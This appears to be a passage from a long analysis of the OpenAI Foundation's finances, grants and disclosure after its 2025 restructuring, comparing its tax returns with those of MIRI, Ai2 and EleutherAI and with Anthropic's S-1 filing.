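Because 26 percent is a rounded figure, the result could be from $529 billion to $550 billion. It would be higher if new shares had diluted the foundation's stake by December. The calculation excludes the warrant because it isn't part of the 26 percent; dividing the full $167 billion by 26 percent would incorrectly give $642 billion. The calculation also assumes that the foundation's shares are worth the same as everyone else's. A valuer might have applied a discount because they are hard to sell, or a premium for the powers that come with them.

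The company had little cash to distribute. Audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The Financial Times verified the documents independently, according to Quartz (2026). The foundation can hardly count on dividends from a company with such losses, so to raise cash it would have to sell shares, borrow against them or ask the company for money.

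The same accounts include a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". A company that has promised someone shares can record a loss when those shares become more valuable. If that liability includes the foundation's warrant, the same contract is an asset on the foundation's return and a liability in the company's accounts.

A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell and give them a public price. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft of the necessary filing but had not decided when to list. Until OpenAI lists, readers of the return must rely on a private estimate for more than 99.9 percent of the charity's reported wealth.

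Only the foundation can appoint and replace the company's directors, even though Microsoft held slightly more of the company at closing, roughly 27 percent to the foundation's 26. The foundation's influence also depends on agreements with two attorneys general, who secured 20 concessions from OpenAI by Not For Private Gain's count. The balance sheet assigns no value to these powers, and neither the 26 percent nor the $140.2 billion measures them. A change in the foundation's wealth wouldn't affect its right to appoint directors or show whether it ever overrules the company's management.

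### Whether the nonprofit gave up too much

Critics of the restructuring argue that $130 billion was too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company's shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Half of the company was worth about $250 billion at the valuation used for the closing. He reasoned that the nonprofit was selling its claim on the trillions the company would make if artificial general intelligence goes well.

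The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give that future. The old claim entitled the nonprofit to everything above the caps, while the new shares entitle it to 26 percent of whatever shareholders get. The table compares the two, again assuming the caps total $100 billion and leaving out the nonprofit's small investment interest and the warrant.

| Total payout | Under the old claim | With 26 percent |
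|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $300 billion | $200 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The two arrangements are worth the same when total payouts are about 1.35 times the caps. Below that, the nonprofit is better off with shares, and above it the old claim is worth more, by a rapidly growing margin. The new deal is therefore better if OpenAI is expected to become an ordinary successful company, but Mowshowitz's argument is strong if OpenAI's ambitions are taken literally. The actual caps may have been far from $100 billion, which would change the break-even point in dollars but not the ratio.

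The warrant partly restores what the nonprofit lost, because it too pays out only at very high values. OpenAI cites it to argue that the foundation is likely to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a post on thezvi, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares "significant additional equity" meant. He also did not expect the company to honor the warrant. The 2025 return weakens the first objection a little, because it values the warrant at $26.8 billion, about a fifth of the value of the shares. That suggests the warrant is more than a token, though readers still can't work out the formula from this figure.

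OpenAI's defense is that its board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI also had to satisfy regulators. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) reports that the state's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection more than a year after her review began. Such a statement is weaker than a finding that the price was fair. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the foundation's chair, Taylor (2025), emphasized timing instead, writing that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage over the old claim, which might have paid nothing for decades.

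### Basic income and superalignment

Before 2025 the nonprofit's grants were small enough to list on a few pages. *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (TechCrunch, February 2023) used tax filings to trace the charity's money after the for-profit arm opened in 2019. It found that the nonprofit had kept control of all its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars, and that the money eventually financed pilots of universal basic income, or regular, unconditional cash payments.

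OpenAI's grantees included OpenResearch and UBI Charitable, the two nonprofits that later refused WIRED's request for documents. OpenResearch grew out of a research lab that Altman had started at Y Combinator. For 2020, the year after the for-profit arm opened, OpenAI reported about $10.25 million in grants, almost exactly as much as in 2023 and 2024 combined.

TechCrunch concluded that none of the nonprofit's money had paid for the commercial spin-off, but this finding covers only financial assets. The nonprofit contributed other assets to the partnership, and donors had already paid for years of research by the staff who moved there. The finding is therefore consistent with the criticism that charitable resources helped build the business.

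Schedule I lists grant recipients and amounts, but readers must find any link to Altman themselves, because Schedule L leaves out grants to other charities.

By 2024 the emphasis had moved to AI safety.

| Purpose of grants, 2024 | Entries | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superalignment" research | 14 | $4,927,000 | 64.7% |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | $1,000,000 | 13.1% |
| Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit | 1 | $333,333 | 4.4% |
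| Economic opportunity, education, farming and others | 6 | $1,350,000 | 17.7% |
| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 | 100% |

Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, received the largest superalignment grants, $950,000 each, followed by Stanford with $524,000 and Harvard with $518,000. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open AI models, received $250,000 and was the only recipient that wasn't a university or research institute. The University of Michigan appears twice, so the 22 entries cover 21 recipients.

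The list of grants in Schedule I is good evidence that the charity supported outside safety research, because anyone can check the names and amounts with the recipients. It does not cover OpenAI's own safety work, so a reader would not have learned from it that OpenAI disbanded its internal Superalignment team in May 2024.

One recipient, Turnio PBC, is not a charity. It received $500,000 for work on language models in education, health and economics. A charity may pay a business to do charitable work, but it has to make sure the business uses the money for that work. OpenAI wrote that it "may require" a written agreement or regular reports, depending on the recipient and the size of the grant, but did not say whether it had required either from Turnio.

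### Forty-one million dollars in 2025

The foundation's grants rose more than fivefold in 2025, to about $41 million for more than 200 organizations, but fell to nearly zero as a share of its assets.

| Year | Grants | Year-end assets | Grants as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2,641,712 | $22,678,253 | 11.6% |
| 2024 | $7,610,333 | $14,665,036 | 51.9% |
| 2025 | About $41 million | About $167 billion | 0.02% |

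The last percentage is accurate but an unfair measure of generosity, because the foundation received its shares only nine weeks before the end of the year. Weighted by how long the foundation held it, the $167 billion averages about $30 billion over the year, and the grants were 0.14 percent of that. The $41 million in grants was also nearly three times the roughly $14 million that the charity had when the year began.

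It was more than the charity had. The foundation must have obtained at least another $27 million during the year, unless it had promised some of the grants but not yet paid them by 31 December. The most likely source is OpenAI's company. If so, the foundation should have answered "Yes" on Schedule R to receiving a gift or grant from a related organization, where it answered "No" for 2024. That answer would show whether the largest charity in the country still depended on the company it controls for cash.

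Nearly all of the $41 million came from one program. In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The recipients' work includes training young people for technology jobs, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. If the return counts all of these grants in 2025, no more than about $1 million was left for everything else. The charity's support for AI safety research would then have fallen by more than 80 percent from the $6.3 million it gave in 2024, even though its assets grew enormously in 2025.

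That comparison covers only the charity's own grants. In late 2025, OpenAI also introduced a $2 million program for research on AI harms. Some observers called it "grantwashing", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They worried that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and delay independent work while the largest risks went unaddressed.

### No minimum payout

The OpenAI Foundation is still a public charity despite its name, as Aprill explains, and public charities have no general minimum payout. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. Five percent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion, roughly 200 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025. Even as a private foundation, it would not have owed the full amount for 2025, because it had held the shares for only nine weeks.

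The exemption from the payout rule therefore depends on the foundation's tax status, which in turn depends partly on where its cash comes from. Suppose that the company gave it $27 million in 2025. The public support test counts only part of a large gift from a single donor. Using the figures for 2021 to 2024 and ignoring any other income in 2025, the calculation would be:

- Total support: $33.1 million
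- The most that can count from the company (2 percent): $0.66 million
- Public support: $5.03 million + $0.66 million = $5.69 million
- Share: 17.2 percent

That is well below the required third. The foundation could still qualify for 2025 on its 2024 percentage, but a much larger gift in 2026 would lower the percentage further. Selling shares would not lower it, because the test excludes capital gains. Dividends would, because they count toward total support but not public support. The public support lines on future returns could therefore become as important as the asset total.

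### How critics and the foundation read the numbers

Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told the Chronicle that the first community grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity objected to the company's hold over the charity, calling the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spent $50 million or $50 billion.

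The returns partly support Bracy's view. A 2024 grant of $100,000 helped school districts use Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which was built on OpenAI's technology. But most of that year's money went to universities for research on controlling AI systems, which would do little to advertise a chatbot. The 2025 grants also came with few conditions. PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 and told the Chronicle that OpenAI had placed no limits on its advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing for more grants.

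Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared the restructuring with the 1990s conversions of California's nonprofit health insurers, whose new foundations had their own boards. She described OpenAI's nonprofit and the company as tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The nonprofit shares nearly all its directors with the company, and its wealth depends almost entirely on the company's success.

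Taylor sees that tie as the point of the arrangement. If the company does better, the foundation's shares are worth more and it can give away more. Some observers compare the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a drug company and funds research from its stake. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a record of large, predictable grants. The OpenAI Foundation had no such record when the Chronicle wrote about it in January 2026, though that was only three months after the restructuring.

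Taylor's argument is weaker when share prices fall. A 10 percent drop in the company's value would cost the foundation about $14 billion, more than 300 times its 2025 grants. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition wants the foundation to diversify in case the AI boom collapses. OpenAI describes the foundation's power over the company's board as separate from its shares, so selling some of them might not weaken its control. But selling would reduce the foundation's gains if the company keeps growing, and a large sale by the controlling shareholder could alarm other investors.

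Protecting the stake can also conflict with pursuing the mission. Delaying a dangerous model might be what the charity exists to do, but it could reduce the value of the charity's assets by billions of dollars. When the nonprofit recorded its interest at zero, its return would not have shown such a loss.

### From pledges to payments

The foundation has promised much more than it gave in 2025. At the restructuring, it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes protecting society from AI's risks. OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle a timetable. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, the foundation planned to spend $1 billion that year, partly on biological threats. At that pace, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years.

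An advisory commission that OpenAI convened in 2025 urged it to increase the nonprofit's resources significantly and to consult communities about its grants (Fortune, 2026). The foundation has continued the community program, with $9.5 million in June 2026 and another $50 million planned for later in the year (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). These sums are small compared with the $1 billion, most of which would go to other causes.

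By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, 凤凰网 reported. Howard made his criticism before this increase, which partly addresses it. But $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025, and those assets have probably grown since, because OpenAI raised money at higher valuations in 2026.

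The foundation can announce a commitment before paying it and without naming every recipient, but its 2026 return will have to list each US organization that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose. Readers could then see how much of the $1 billion went to AI safety, and whether the money came from selling shares or from the company.

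## Labs that stayed nonprofit, and labs that file no return

OpenAI's returns have contained much less information since the lab moved out of the charity that files them. Some other AI research organizations kept their staff and budget inside a nonprofit. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in Seattle, trains and releases open models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. EleutherAI, which received $250,000 from the OpenAI nonprofit in 2024, also develops open models.

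### Three nonprofits beside OpenAI

The Ai2 figures come mainly from ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, and the MIRI figures come from its 2024 return. The EleutherAI revenue figure comes from Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a commercial profile that gives no year and lists no Form 990 data.

| | OpenAI nonprofit | Ai2 | MIRI | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 2024, Form 990 | 2024, Form 990-PF | 2024, Form 990 | No data |
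| Revenue | $691,271 | $205,844,739 | $1,534,913 | About $2.8 million |
| Expenses | $7,775,308 | $145,416,532 | $6,508,701 | No data |
| Highest pay | $240,176, from related organizations | $2,077,465 | $599,970 | No data |
| Independent directors | 8 of 9 | Form doesn't ask | 3 of 5 | No data |
| Related organizations | 13 | At least one controlled entity | None reported | No data |
| Access to internal documents | Only "as required by law" | Form doesn't ask | On its website and on request | No data |

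MIRI's return covers the whole organization, so it includes details of staffing and finances that nobody could work out for OpenAI's laboratory from the OpenAI nonprofit's return. MIRI reported 28 employees and spent $4,895,175 on pay and benefits, three quarters of its budget. Contributions halved in 2024 to $595,907, and MIRI spent almost $5 million more than it received. Its remaining net assets of $15.2 million would last about three years at that rate.

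Pay is also easier to investigate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who chairs MIRI's board and is its head researcher, earned $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. His 2024 pay equaled 39 percent of MIRI's revenue that year. MIRI doesn't explain the increase, but it says the board reviewed salary comparisons, discussed them and voted, and that anyone with a conflict stayed out of the discussion and the vote. If MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also sits on the board and he and Yudkowsky both stepped aside, the three independent directors decided. MIRI also paid the researcher Edward Kmett about $600,000 in 2021.

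MIRI's share of independent directors is more informative than OpenAI's, though it is lower, at 60 percent against 89 percent. Three of MIRI's directors received no pay, so they are presumably the independent ones. MIRI also attached no Schedule L, which means it reported no loans, grants or business deals with insiders. Because MIRI is itself the lab, this covers the lab's own suppliers and customers, whereas OpenAI's "No" answers covered a charity that did hardly any business.

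MIRI also had its accounts audited. It reconciles the audited statements with its return on Schedule D, and total expenses in the two differ by only $27,581, all of it investment fees. OpenAI reported no audit for the same year.

MIRI's chief financial officer signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025, ten days before Sam Altman signed OpenAI's. MIRI, with 28 employees and no related companies, also used most of the filing extension, so OpenAI's complicated group structure can't be the whole reason for its delay.

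These differences don't show that staying nonprofit makes a lab better governed, because the nonprofits are also much smaller. Ai2 spent $145 million in 2024, while OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year. OpenAI said it set up its for-profit arm because it needed billions of dollars, and a lab that raises that much from investors is likely to have a structure that Form 990 covers badly.

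### What these returns leave out

Ai2 filed Form 990 for 2021 and 2022 but, unlike the other labs, switched to Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, for 2023 and 2024. The most likely reason is that too much of its money came from too few donors for it to pass the public support tests. Contributions made up 99 percent of its 2024 revenue.

Form 990-PF has no equivalent of Form 990's Part VI, so Ai2 no longer has to report how many of its directors are independent, whether it has a whistleblower policy or who may see its bylaws. The form also lacks Schedule J. Oren Etzioni, who stepped down as Ai2's chief executive in September 2022, received $2,635,099 that year. Schedule J should show how much of that was salary. Form 990-PF gives no such breakdown for the $2,077,465 that his successor, Ali Farhadi, received in 2024.

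In exchange, Ai2 can no longer withhold its donors' names from the public. Its 2024 return should therefore show who gave most of its $203.7 million in contributions. OpenAI and MIRI don't have to make their donors' names public. The change also means that Ai2, with $139 million in assets, files as a private foundation, while the OpenAI Foundation, with $167 billion, files as a public charity.

Ai2's return for 2024 lists four research leaders, with pay from $746,536 to $1,004,724. OpenAI's returns have named hardly any of its researchers since 2020.

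Ai2's return may not cover everything it does. Return data reproduced by Civic Intelligence include a "schedule of controlled entities", which the form requires only from a foundation that owns such an entity. If any of these entities is taxed as a corporation, its own accounts stay confidential. Ai2's 2022 list of well-paid staff included the technical director of an incubator, which suggests that start-ups were part of its work. The value of research that leaves through a start-up would appear on Ai2's return only if money or shares came back. ProPublica also flags that Ai2 reported transactions with insiders in 2022. Schedule L, where these are reported, also covers fairly priced deals, so the disclosure isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

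EleutherAI's data must be missing for a different reason, because its revenue is far too high for the short form. It became tax-exempt only in November 2023, and Holdings may not have loaded its returns. Anyone can write to EleutherAI for a copy. OpenAI's own Schedule I lists a grant to EleutherAI, which made up about 9 percent of EleutherAI's revenue if the $2.8 million is for 2024.

A lab's work is harder to trace before the lab has its own tax exemption. A young project often relies on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations on the project's behalf. The sponsor's return combines that money with the money of its other projects, and it names the project's leaders only if they are paid enough to be listed.

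MIRI reported $25.8 million in contributions for 2021, but its public support calculation includes only $5.3 million for that year. The remaining $20.5 million was probably excluded as "unusual grants". That amount is more than MIRI received in the next three years combined, and the return doesn't show who gave it.

A reader may also have to combine several parts of the return to understand one person's pay. Jimmy Rintjema, MIRI's chief financial officer, has zero in the main pay column and $117,221 under other compensation. Schedule F, which covers activities abroad, lists the same amount for one independent contractor who handles MIRI's finances, bookkeeping and government filings from elsewhere in North America. Rintjema, who signed the return, is therefore probably a contractor, although Part VII lists him like any other officer.

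### Ratings built on the returns

Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, uses financial and accountability data from Form 990. Its page on Ai2 lists the institute as publicly supported, but Ai2 filed private foundation returns for 2023 and 2024, so the listing may be out of date. If Ai2 continues to file Form 990-PF, its returns won't give evaluators up-to-date information about its governance policies.

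The share of a nonprofit's spending that goes to executives can be misleading. ProPublica puts MIRI's at 19.1 percent in 2023 and 48.1 percent in 2024, but MIRI probably began reporting some researchers' pay as executive compensation, perhaps by classifying them as key employees. Other salaries fell by $1.6 million in 2024, and executive compensation and other salaries together rose by only 4.5 percent. The officers and directors named in the 2024 return received less than half of the $3.1 million reported as executive compensation, and Yudkowsky's pay rose by 5 percent.

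### A lab with no charity in control

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has never had a nonprofit parent. It is a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business took in 2025. It does not file a Form 990, and it had no duty to publish audited accounts until it decided to sell shares to the public.

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, sets out who controls Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and is selling only one.

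| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

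Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, to balance its public benefit goals with profit. The founders' single Class F share gives them more votes than all other shareholders combined in elections for the remaining directors, so public shareholders can't elect anyone without the founders' consent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' voting power ends once their company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. These terms are public, even if a critic could object to them. OpenAI's 2024 return shows that the directors elect themselves, but it shows little else about how they could be removed.

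### The two kinds of disclosure compared

The table compares what US securities rules require from a company like Anthropic with what Form 990 requires from a charity like OpenAI's nonprofit.

| Subject | Securities filing | Form 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Share classes, and the stakes of directors, top executives and holders of more than 5 percent | Percentage owned of related companies, which OpenAI left blank |
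| Executive equity | Value of each year's awards, and shares held | Equity already taxed, and a question about equity plans |
| Accounts | Audited, for the whole group | The filer only, often unaudited |
| Related-party dealings | Dealings above $120,000 with directors, executives, large holders and their families | Mostly dealings with the charity itself |
| Updates during the year | Quarterly accounts, and major events within four business days | None |
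| Pay below executive level | Generally none | Key employees and the five best-paid others |
| Grants to US organizations | No list | Every recipient of more than $5,000 |

**Ownership.** A charity has no owners, so Form 990 can include less detail about ownership without leaving out anything about the charity. The missing detail matters when the charity controls a business that has owners. Securities rules also require a company to attach its charter and bylaws, the kind of documents that OpenAI refused to give WIRED.

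Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year* (2026). The company had recently doubled his salary to $1.4 million. KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year* places him in the middle ranks of technology chief executives.

Under Form 990 rules, the pay columns would have omitted any equity he had not yet paid tax on, as they omitted the profits interests at OpenAI. The $18 million is the value of one year's awards on the day he received them, not a measure of his wealth. The ownership table shows his total stake.

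*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Form 990 has no line for a subsidiary's future commitments. Mowshowitz disputes the emphasis on losses. He argues that Anthropic was profitable, and that a loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes after the company's own shares rose in price. He also calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Consolidated accounts give both sides the same figures for the whole group, though they don't settle such disputes.

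**Related-party dealings.** Large investors can also be suppliers, and the terms of their deals may constrain a lab more than any director does. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is limited to 12 percent. A safety advocate might reasonably worry about these targets, because delaying a model release could cause Anthropic to miss one. OpenAI's nonprofit didn't have to attach any of its companies' contracts with investors to its Form 990.

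Rijo also found from the securities filing that Amodei votes the shares held by two charities. If these charities file US returns, the returns would list the shares as an asset but not show who votes them.

**Updates during the year.** The first public version of Anthropic's filing, on 26 October, lacked full third-quarter results. Some critics accused the company of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare them and correctly expected them in the next amendment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 3 November, within five weeks of the end of the quarter, that an amended filing gave revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

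Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, for 2026, should be due at the end of March 2027, more than seven months before the OpenAI nonprofit's extended deadline for its 2026 return. A listed company must also report its chief executive's departure within four business days, whereas OpenAI's sworn account of Altman's dismissal took a year to appear.

### Where the securities filing is weaker

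A company publishes an S-1 only if it wants to sell shares. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and the SEC reviewed it in private for almost five months before the public version appeared. Investors and critics then had just over three weeks to read it before Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, and the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic had kept raising money privately, the S-1 would not have become public, whereas a charity has to file whether or not it needs investors.

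The S-1 is also partly a sales document. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The SEC doesn't vouch for the content, and the cover page includes a warning saying so. But investors can sue over material misstatements, so a company has a stronger reason to be careful than most charities do when they complete Part VI.

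A stock exchange listing doesn't guarantee an independent board either. Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, where it counts as a "controlled company" and may therefore go without a majority of independent directors, although the Trust's power to elect a majority of the board may serve a similar purpose. Nasdaq also defines independence differently from Form 990, so a reader can't directly compare Anthropic's count of independent directors with OpenAI's eight out of nine.

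Form 990 remains the better source on ordinary researchers' pay. Securities rules generally require disclosure of pay only for directors and a handful of top executives, so Anthropic can pay many researchers very large sums without naming them. MIRI, with a budget of $6.5 million, had to publish the pay of six people whose title was "employee".
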